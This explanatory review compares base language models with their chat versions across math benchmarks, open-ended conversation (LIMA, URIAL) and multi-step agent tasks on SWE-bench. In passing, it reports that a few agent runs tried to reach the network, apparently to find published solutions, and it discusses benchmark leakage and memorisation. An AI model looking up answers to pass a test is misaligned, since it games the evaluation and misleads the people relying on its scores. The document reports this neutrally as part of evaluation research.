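The results on Math-500 were different and depended heavily on the marking program. The base version of Qwen3-14B beat the chat version by 10.8 points under the standard grader, but by only 0.8 under another program, Math-Verify. The same change of grader reduced the Qwen3-8B base model's lead from 12.4 points to zero. Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found errors in both programs. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one-quarter because the model had typeset the fraction in a slightly different style, and both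 programs rejected "C" where the key had "(C)".

Under Math-Verify, no base model led by more than 0.8 points, while five chat models led by between 3.4 and 30.6. (Under the standard grader, Llama3-3B's chat version led by 38.2.) So even with special decoding and twenty attempts, the base models had no clear lead on the harder mathematics test. For Math-Perturb Hard, the paper gives scores only for chat models. Kimi-K2, for example, scored 94.2% on Math-500 but 76.3% on Math-Perturb Hard. Without the base model's score, we can't tell whether instruction tuning contributed to the drop.

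### Format, sampling and luck

The GSM8K scores without examples probably reflect something other than mathematical ability. The chat version of Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, solved 67.6% of these simple problems, while the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, more than a thousand times smaller, solved 84.8%. Yet Kimi-K2 solved around 90% of the much harder Math-500 problems, and 95.8% of GSM8K once it had seen examples.

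Formatting errors would explain this. Munjal and colleagues required chat models to reply in JSON, a structured data format, with the reasoning in one field and a "short and direct" answer in another. Base models could write freely, and a small language model extracted the answer from their text. A chat model might have written "64 dollars" where the answer key had "64", and eight solved examples would have shown it what to write. This is a guess, but it fits the results better than the idea that a trillion-parameter model can't do primary-school arithmetic.

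The sampling methods were even less equal than their names suggest. The chat models ran at a temperature of 0.05, which is close to always choosing the most probable token. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this temperature raises their ratio to (0.6/0.4)^20, or about 3,300 to 1. Twenty samples will then often be nearly identical, and pass@20 will be little higher than pass@1. Chain-of-thought decoding, by contrast, forces twenty different openings. Raising the temperature would have helped the chat models, though perhaps not enough to make the comparison equal. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a measure of how uniform a model's repeated answers are. On 200 questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 28.5% for a chat model and 1% for its base version.

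Varied answers also help when the right one is easy to guess, and this probably inflated the base models' MedCalc scores. Many clinical scores for risk, severity and diagnosis are small whole numbers. If a score can take eight values, a model that guesses at random will find the right one within twenty attempts 93% of the time. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B got 93.3% in the diagnosis category, far above the 68.3% of Kimi-K2's chat version, but it seems unlikely that such a small model is better at diagnosis. Every base model scored higher than its chat version in the diagnosis and risk categories, but results were mixed for laboratory values, which tend to be harder to guess.

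These problems leave little evidence that the base models are better at GSM8K or MedCalc, and none that the chat models have lost an ability. The chat models' recovery on GSM8K after eight examples is direct evidence against such a loss.

### When the test understates the base model

Base models can also lose marks because of format. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of Alibaba's base models for mathematics with different prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. The table shows the percentage of Math-500 problems each model solved.

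| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation format used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| The question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |

The larger model's score ranges from zero to 69% with no change to the network. Liu and colleagues suspect that the bare question worked best because Alibaba had included question-and-answer text from chat models in the pretraining data. If so, these "base" models had already had some chat-style training. The base Llama and DeepSeek models answered questions more often with a template than without one, so no single format is fair to every base model.

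Other researchers have found similar effects. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that adding the chat template to a mathematics prompt, without changing its content, lowered accuracy in all six models tested. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), putting one worked problem in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on Math-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, though training the model on a single problem raised it further.

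A poor base score makes any later training look more useful. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought the model back to the score it already had without the template. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that had credited reinforcement learning with improving reasoning. They found that the papers reported much lower scores for the models before reinforcement learning than others had.

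*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of such a gain can come from how answers are marked. Many marking programs look for the final answer inside a typeset box, a convention from mathematics datasets. On one science question, a base model ended with a sentence naming option B, and the version trained by reinforcement learning put "B" in a box. Both were right, but a program that read only boxes gave the base model no credit.

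Lyu generated answers from four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each a base model and a version trained from it, then marked the same answers twice. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than the base models when marked by programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 points higher when marked by a program that also accepted answers stated in the text. Across the comparisons in which the public programs' marks showed a clear gain, 82% of that gain was a change of format, or 77% when language models read the answers independently. Counting every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the 82% to 75%. The format effect was close to zero on free-form mathematics, where both kinds of model usually boxed their answers, and for a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe.

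Base scores can also be too high. If test questions and their solutions were in the pretraining data, a base model can continue them from memory, and a plain-text prompt may make this easier than a chat template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests that this happened in Qwen's results without a template. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) detects leaked items by having base models continue test questions, and gives no credit for those items. It reports that leakage has spread from post-training to base models.

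### The same prompt and the same sampling

Few comparisons avoid all of these problems. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) comes close for one unusual task, in which a model has to write out the whole set of acceptable answers. A base model and its chat version both scored about 0.384 on a scale from 0 to 1 when given the same plain-text prompt with three examples. The chat model scored 0.417 with its own template, a difference that a test using only the shared prompt would have missed.

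The best evidence for base models comes from factual recall. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a competition where models had to supply facts from memory, such as the area of a lake. The base model's prompt gave the areas of several other places in complete sentences, then ended with a sentence about the place in question that stopped just before the number. To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad asked about 100 places in several wordings and sampled 8 to 12 answers each time. They counted the most common answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true area, and scored each model version by its best wording.

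| Model | Base, unfinished sentence | Chat, unfinished sentence | Chat, own format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

With 100 questions, the gaps in the last two rows could be due to chance, but those for the two Gemma-3 models are far too large. The chat models did about equally badly in both formats, so neither the prompt nor the number of samples explains the Gemma-3 gaps. The two 27B models come from the same company, so the damage seems to depend on the details of a particular post-training run.

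The base model also did better in the competition itself, where Khalil and Mourad scored 0.684 with Gemma-3-27B's base model and 0.568 with its chat version, even though they had given the chat version a detailed prompt, solved examples and extra yes-or-no checks. The gap was widest for areas (0.820 against 0.617) and almost absent for shared borders between countries (0.958 against 0.946). Post-training may degrade recall of obscure numbers more than recall of facts that appear in many documents.

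Khalil and Mourad infer that Gemma-3-27B lost facts during fine-tuning, because at least one sampled answer was right for 95% of the places with the base model but only 69% with the chat model. But with so few samples, a fact can look lost when the model has only become unlikely to produce it.

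## Conversation and instructions: prompting a base model to act as an assistant

People mostly ask chat models for advice, explanations, plans and drafts, which are harder for a program to mark than exam answers. To test how models handle these open-ended requests, researchers ask people or another language model to compare two replies or score each one. These judges respond to tone and layout as well as content, and according to the superficial alignment hypothesis, tone and layout are what post-training teaches.

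### A chat model from 1,000 examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with good responses, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing dataset. They chose varied prompts but kept the responses in a consistent style.

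Crowd workers then compared single replies to 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's reply, or saw no significant difference, in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won the other 57% of its comparisons outright. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

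Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in this paper and saw the results as strong support for it. The results show that a little training is enough to get replies people like, but not that more post-training adds nothing. GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003 came from different base models, so nobody can tell how much of each gap came from pretraining.

None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation, and in six of ten test conversations the model failed to follow the request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and trained again. Failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model to converse from nothing, so it had probably learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

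### URIAL: three examples and no training

If 1,000 training examples are enough, a few examples in the prompt might be too. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried this with a fixed prompt called URIAL, which gives a base model the following text to continue:

1. A preamble introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and describes the assistant as helpful, honest and careful about harm.
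2. Three solved examples follow, each with a query and an answer. They ask how to torture a friend who stole money (the answer declines and offers other advice), how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are.
3. The user's question comes last, followed by the label for an answer.

Lin and colleagues wrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, usually with a greeting, a numbered list and a friendly closing. The preamble and examples total 1,011 tokens and stay the same for every question.

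GPT-4 scored replies to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the safety of replies to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average of all six scores.

| Model | Base, no examples | Base, URIAL | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

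With URIAL, two of the three base models scored slightly higher than their chat versions. The style of the examples mattered a lot. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B examples with plain, brief answers, it averaged only 3.18, and its replies were less than half as long as with URIAL. Some of URIAL's success may therefore come from the judges' preference for long, friendly, well-organised text, although human raters also favoured URIAL in comparisons.

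Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can make a model forget things. For example, Mistral-7B's base model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the chat version answered that it hadn't. But a single reply to one wording of the question can't show that the chat model had lost the fact. Lin and colleagues also warn that programming, mathematics and acting as an interactive agent may still require fine-tuning.

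### Counting the tokens that change

Lin and colleagues also compared base and chat models token by token:

1. They gave a question to the chat model and recorded its reply, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position in the reply, they gave the base model the question and everything the chat model had written up to that point.
3. They looked up where the chat model's next token stood in the base model's ranking.

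Across 1,000 questions, the token that the chat version of Llama-2-7B chose was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues call the tokens outside the top three "shifted". Most of these related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Shifted tokens were most common near the start of a reply. In a reply about a breed of dog, the breed's name and weight were also the base model's first choices.

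Later papers have found similar patterns. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that base and chat models disagree less as a reply goes on. *The Imitation Game* (2026) did the same count for models trained on reasoning and found that after supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of tokens were still the base model's first choice and 5.5% were shifted. Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer tokens, but most of those were words for calculating and reasoning. So the finding that shifts are mostly about style may hold only for models trained to be polite assistants.

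A base model could agree with the chat model on most tokens and still write a very different reply on its own. At every position, it is given the reply that the chat model has already started, and that text is strong evidence that a competent assistant is writing. If the base model wrote the reply itself, it would diverge at the first disagreement. If disagreements made up 22.3% of tokens and were spread evenly, the first would come at about the fourth or fifth token (1/0.223 ≈ 4.5), and in practice they come early. After that, the base model might write another question or a page of forum chatter, which the agreement count would not measure.

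The count also gives every token equal weight, even though many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are easy to predict in any fluent text. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet it could be very hard to work out which 5% to change and how.

A few tokens can greatly change a model's accuracy on competition mathematics. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two gave nearly identical probabilities at more than 98% of positions in the trained model's solutions. The team let the base model write solutions but had the trained model choose the token wherever the two differed strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised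 accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy back to 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

The base model needed the trained model to determine where its output should change and which token to use. In conversation, the necessary changes may be easier to supply. Lin and colleagues found that a base model could answer fluently once its reply began "Thank you for asking! The". Counting the changed tokens doesn't show how easily the changes can be supplied, so the scores of prompted base models are better evidence.

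### Follow-up questions and stronger models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models, including GPT-4's base version, which OpenAI let them use. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the replies from 1 to 10. In each pair below, the base model with URIAL comes first and the chat version second.

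| Model | First question | Follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

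The base model scores higher than its chat version only on the first question, and only for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, which Lin and colleagues had also tested. For newer or stronger models, the chat version scores much higher. Follow-up questions account for 73% of the gap between the base and chat versions of Llama-3-70B, and 80% of the gap for GPT-4.

The prompt seems a likelier reason than weaker conversational ability for GPT-4's base model scoring below Llama-2-70B's. Each of URIAL's examples ends after one answer, so none shows a question that refers to the previous one. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was the problem and extended the examples to two turns. With Llama-3.1-8B, the follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, then to 6.71 after they added three more two-turn examples under a separate heading. The chat version scored 7.73. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the best two-turn prompt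 raised the score from 5.55 to 6.31, compared with 7.21 for the chat version. Better examples therefore closed about half of the gap on follow-ups. LIMA had also improved with 30 dialogues. Zhao and colleagues don't report a two-turn prompt for GPT-4's base model, whose score of 5.04 probably understates what it can do.

They also found that much of URIAL's success came from decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2's base model scored 6.61 on first questions without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Its score without examples depended heavily on the settings, especially the temperature, while the chat version's hardly changed. So one effect of post-training is that a model writes well even when the software samples tokens at random.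 Comparing the two with a chat model's usual settings can make the base model look much worse than it is.

Zhao and colleagues put up to 50 high-quality examples in Mistral's prompt and up to 250 in Llama-3.1-8B's. Scores on first questions stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. Scores on follow-up questions fell as examples were added, eventually below those of the base model without a prompt, presumably because each example was a conversation that ended after one answer.

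Careful selection helped more. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on first questions from 6.95 to 7.81, about two-thirds of the way to the chat version's 8.27. But they chose the examples using scores on MT-Bench itself, so some of the gain may not carry over. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a different set of requests, the same prompts brought smaller and less consistent gains.

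The official chat versions were trained on much more data than any prompt could hold, so for a fairer comparison Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on examples from the same collection. On first questions, prompting and fine-tuning were about equally good for Mistral-7B-v0.2 with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, even though its examples, like those in the prompts, had only one turn. A base model seems to repeat the pattern of the examples in its prompt, including where each conversation ends, while training on the same examples leaves it freer to continue the conversation.

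The comparison between base and chat models also depends on who did the post-training. *RIDE* (2025), which selects and restyles examples more systematically than URIAL, reports that Mistral-7B-v0.1's base model beat its chat version on all three of the paper's test sets. This is one of the two pairs in which the base model had already won on first questions with URIAL. On those questions, Mistral's next chat version scored 0.75 points higher than its predecessor, while the next base model with URIAL scored 0.5 points lower. The base model's win may therefore be due as much to weak early post-training as to the strength of base models.

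### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether post-training works by teaching a model how requests relate to answers. If it does, training without the requests should fail. They took LIMA's data, slightly enlarged to 1,030 examples, deleted every instruction, and trained two base models of about 7 billion parameters each on only the responses. A judge model then compared the results with the same base models trained on complete examples. A score of 50% would mean equal quality.

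| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics word problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models that had never seen an instruction in fine-tuning followed instructions almost as well as those that had. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment and also concludes that base models can already process instructions. Even models trained on mathematics problems or poems answered unrelated requests fairly normally, although the mathematics model tended to end its answers with a number, as in its training data. Only training on chess failed, because that model responded to nearly everything with a chess game.

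Hewitt and colleagues also measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to a good response to a different instruction. The Llama-2-7B base model did so 80.4% of the time and the fine-tuned version 77.4%. The base model could match answers to requests, but it assigned a higher probability to other text, such as more questions, than to any answer.

Their last experiment used no training. A short program changed Llama-2-7B's probabilities at every step:

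new probability ∝ base probability × e^score.

Hewitt's blog post, also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, gives the main scores. A word that has already appeared in the reply gets −1.5, which multiplies its probability by e^−1.5, or about 0.22, before rescaling. The score of the token that ends the reply rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. Fifteen words get fixed scores, mostly to stop the model from repeating template markers or making excuses. With these three rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons instead of 2.4%. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10% and 16%.

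The penalty on repeated words resembles the repetition penalty in URIAL's settings, and both made a base model look much more like an assistant. But 24.4% is far from 50%, and Hewitt and colleagues describe many of the replies as merely reasonable. They also gave their base models a chat template the models had never learned, so the 2.4% is a poor measure of what a well-prompted base model can do. The experiments show that an assistant of LIMA's quality needs very little training, but they don't test whether extensive post-training adds anything beyond that.

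In prompts, too, most of the benefit came from the answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's three examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83 on first questions, compared with 6.95 with the complete examples and 6.25 with no examples. Removing the answers instead lowered the score to 4.48. Pairing each answer with the wrong question gave 5.69, worse than no examples, so it did matter whether the answers fitted their questions.

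### Base models that have already read chat transcripts

All these results could have a simpler explanation. If a base model's pretraining data include conversations with ChatGPT, it has already learned how an assistant talks, and a short prompt only has to elicit that behavior. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining. Its results resembled those of Llama-2-7B, for which there was no such assurance.

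Other models' output has become harder to keep out of pretraining data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's old davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, because newer ones such as Llama and Mistral may have learned from such output. Some developers add it on purpose. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes turning ordinary documents into about 300 billion tokens of instructions and answers, then pretraining small models on them from scratch. These models are trained only to predict text, but all of that text looks like a chat.

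The source of a base model's skill as an assistant affects what a comparison can show about post-training, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best output. Chat text in pretraining makes the model more likely to continue a prompt with an assistant's reply, even before post-training. Prompts like URIAL should then work better, and the base and chat models should agree on more tokens, even if ordinary web pages teach a model little about acting as an assistant. A small gap between a recent base model and its chat version may only mean that some of the post-training happened during pretraining.

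So far, newer base models have not become interchangeable with chat models, and the scores of Llama-3 and GPT-4 with URIAL show the opposite trend. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gave identical prompts to the base and chat versions of OLMo-3-7B. The base model's replies averaged 433 tokens, while the chat model's averaged 31. The chat model also refused requests more often, by 19 to 34 percentage points depending on how the prompt described the situation.

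The cleanest control is a model whose pretraining data predate chatbots. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on texts from 1700 to 1913, mostly books. They then fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples modelled on LIMA's. A modern model wrote most of the instructions, but the responses used only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words. The pretraining data include a few later texts because library records misdated them.

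The result was a weak but usable assistant. On 376 requests that made sense for a model of that period, it won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a model half its size that had learned from answers by modern chat models. When Luo and colleagues asked about 576 historical events from before the cutoff, the base model gave correct information about 6.1% of them and the fine-tuned model about 20.5%. A thousand short examples are unlikely to have taught the model the additional history, so most of that knowledge was probably already in the base model. The base model received only the bare question, so a prompt like URIAL might also have brought out some of this knowledge.

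Talkie-1930, a larger model trained on text from before 1931, improved far more in the same test. It gave both the correct year and information for 2.9% of events before fine-tuning and 34.5% after. However, its post-training relied on modern models and could have taught it some history. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, suggests that performance changed more than knowledge. Talkie's base and fine-tuned versions scored 20.3 and 22.6 on knowledge questions, but 12.6 and 32.9 on tasks that required writing in keeping with the period.

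## Multi-step computer tasks: base models as agents

Many computer tasks take dozens of steps rather than a single reply. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, reads files, changes some code, runs tests and tries again. An agent is a language model that works this way using a scaffold, a program that reads the model's output, runs the command in it, adds the result to the text and has the model continue. Lin and colleagues warned that agent tasks might still require fine-tuning, and early tests supported the warning. In 2026, however, two base models fixed more than a third of the bugs in a standard test once researchers presented the work as a document to continue.

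### Why agent tasks are hard for base models

The scaffold can run a command only if the model writes it in the required format, and small error rates compound over many steps. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, measured format errors during the pretraining of their own base model. The scaffold could parse 88.8% of the model's turns at the end of the first stage and 99.4% at the end of the second. If one unparseable turn ruined a run and errors were independent, about 3% of 30-step runs would survive at the first rate (0.888^30) and about 83% at the second (0.994^30). Many scaffolds let a model try again, so the real loss is smaller.

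A base model may also keep writing after its turn ends, because the computer's output follows each command in the log it is predicting. In *Before They Can Solve*, a study from NVIDIA, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ended the prompt with a label announcing an action. One base model continued with prose 47.9% of the time, and in more than half of those cases it then invented computer output or a user message. In a small test, writing the first characters of the action for the model raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50%, because prose no longer fitted. Having the model write a short plan first made results worse, apparently because the plan gave it more text to continue.

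The model also has to detect when the task is finished. Qin and colleagues saw base models submit their work before changing any file, or repeatedly issue the same command.

### METR's test of GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a comparison of models that included the base version of GPT-4. The 195 tasks included repairing servers, building a simple web service, solving programming puzzles and answering hard science questions. With a simple scaffold and a prompt that demonstrated how an agent behaves, the base model succeeded on 5% (±2) of the tasks. The June 2023 chat version succeeded on 30% (±6) with the same scaffold.

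METR then tried to improve the chat model's performance by adding tools, changing the prompts and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score to 38% (plus or minus 6), but the gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had made a much larger difference, about as large as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

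The base model's score is weak evidence about its abilities. METR spent only a day or two on prompting it and wrote that better results were probably possible. The choice of tasks also favoured tuned models, because METR included some groups of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded on at least one task in the group. The base model may hardly have worked as an agent. A fifth of the total weight went to GPQA, a set of science questions that normally come with four options, so a model that guessed on those and failed everything else would score 5% on average (0.2 × 0.25).

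METR concluded that models need fine-tuning for instruction-following and basic agent skills before evaluation. This is one position in the dispute over whether safety tests should include base models.

### The agent's log as a document

*APTBench* (2025), an earlier project also led by Qin, treated most agent tests as unusable during pretraining. It asked base models multiple-choice and completion questions taken from other agents' logs instead. A year later, Qin and colleagues had base models do the tasks themselves. Their method, ASAP, adapts existing scaffolds so that the model only ever has to continue a log. It has three parts:

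1. The log looks like an ordinary technical document. Each step has a heading in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, then some free-form thinking, then a command between XML tags, which mark where it begins and ends. The model stops writing at the closing tag. The scaffold runs the command, inserts the real output between another pair of tags and has the model continue.
2. The log opens with the first three steps of another model's attempt at the same task. Instruction-tuned models such as Kimi K2.5 made these attempts. The steps may list the project's files or open some of them, but Qin and colleagues checked that they did not reveal the solution.
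3. The scaffold gives one hint after each kind of structural failure. If the model submits its work without having edited a source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and adds a reminder to make an edit. If the model repeats an action, the scaffold blocks it and suggests a different approach. A second failure of the same kind ends the run.

Qin and colleagues tested six open base models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. To solve a problem, the model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. They used two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and ran each task eight times, with at most 30 steps per run. Pass@1 and pass@8 are percentages, and "all 8" is the number of tasks that the model solved in every run.

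| Base model | SWE-agent, pass@1 | SWE-agent, pass@8 | SWE-agent, all 8 | OpenHands, pass@1 | OpenHands, pass@8 | OpenHands, all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 | 19.7 | 44.8 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 16 | 33.0 | 55.4 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 | 39.2 | 61.8 | 69 |
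| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 70 |

Guessing can hardly explain these results, because a random change to the code is very unlikely to pass the tests. The repeated runs also show that the models' abilities were uneven. If Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's chance of success under SWE-agent had been 34.2% on every task, it would have solved about 97% of them at least once in eight attempts and almost none in all eight. Instead, it solved 67 tasks every time and 219 never. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 121 tasks at least once but none every time.

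Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did slightly better under OpenHands than MiMo-V2.5's base model, which has about nine times as many parameters (310 billion, according to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5* page).

The models may have memorized some of the fixes, since SWE-bench Verified uses public code and came out in 2024. Qin and colleagues also checked whether the models looked up answers online. The models tried to use the network in 144 of 24,000 runs, apparently to find a solution in 17 of them, which is far too few to affect the results. The base models also had some success on other tasks, scoring between 12.5% and 26.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and between 14.6% and 29.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires research over many searches.

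### How much the opening helps

A model already trained to follow instructions wrote the opening, so a base model's score may partly reflect that other model's ability. The opening demonstrates the format, but it may also point to the relevant files. Qin and colleagues measured the effect of its length on 100 of the tasks, with three runs each. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

| Steps in the opening | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
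|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 42.0 |

Both base models kept at least two-thirds of their score without any opening steps from the other model, so most of their success doesn't depend on those steps. Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA similarly found, using different software, that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's base model solved 20.2% of SWE-bench Verified from the task description alone.

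It is less clear why the opening adds 9 to 14 points. Qin and colleagues replaced the openings with new ones from another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and the scores changed by at most 3 points, so the exact choice of opening matters little. But the new openings also came from attempts at the same tasks, so they could have pointed to the same files. An opening from an unrelated task would demonstrate the format without giving information about the bug. Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because some longer openings contained parts of the correct fix.

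### The same models after post-training

Qin and colleagues also tested the post-trained versions of the two strongest models. They ran these in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold, without ASAP's opening or hints, so both the model and the set-up differ in each comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Result or behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
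|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Edited the code again after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Produced no change to the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The post-trained versions did better even though only the base models had an opening to help them. MiMo's base model solved 59.4% of tasks in eight attempts, fewer than its post-trained version solved in one.

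The base models solved fewer tasks partly because they often failed to finish. MiMo's base model produced no change to the code in about a third of its runs. When it did produce one, the change was correct about 58% of the time, compared with 75% for the post-trained version. If it had produced changes as often as the post-trained version, and the same share of them had been correct as before, it would have solved about 57% of the tasks, closing about half of the gap. The same calculation for Qwen closes a little over a quarter of the gap. These estimates are probably too high, because the runs that produced no change are likely to involve harder tasks.

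Post-training therefore seems to have made the models' changes better as well as more frequent. It may not have taught them more about programming, since a model that revises its code after a failed test will submit better work with the same knowledge.

For Qwen, the true gap may be wider than 15 points. Yu and colleagues list a public score of 69.2% for the post-trained version, 20 points more than it scored in Qin and colleagues' test. Only about half of its runs in that test ended with a submission, so the set-up may have lowered its score.

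Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them in SWE-agent. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 34.2% with ASAP to 37.5% after fine-tuning, and Qwen3.5-9B rose from 21.9% to 24.6%. The two weakest models gained much more, with Qwen3-30B-A3B going from 7.4% to 19.6% and Gemma4-26B-A4B from 7.1% to 18.7%. For the stronger models, ASAP did nearly as well as this light training. For the weaker ones, either ASAP left some ability unused or the training added some.

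### How an interface can hide ability

The format of the log made a bigger difference than the opening. When Qin and colleagues used JSON, the share of the 100 tasks solved fell from 33.0% to 4.3% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's base model and from 42.0% to 14.7% for MiMo's. Testing only with JSON would have made Qwen's base model look nearly useless as an agent.

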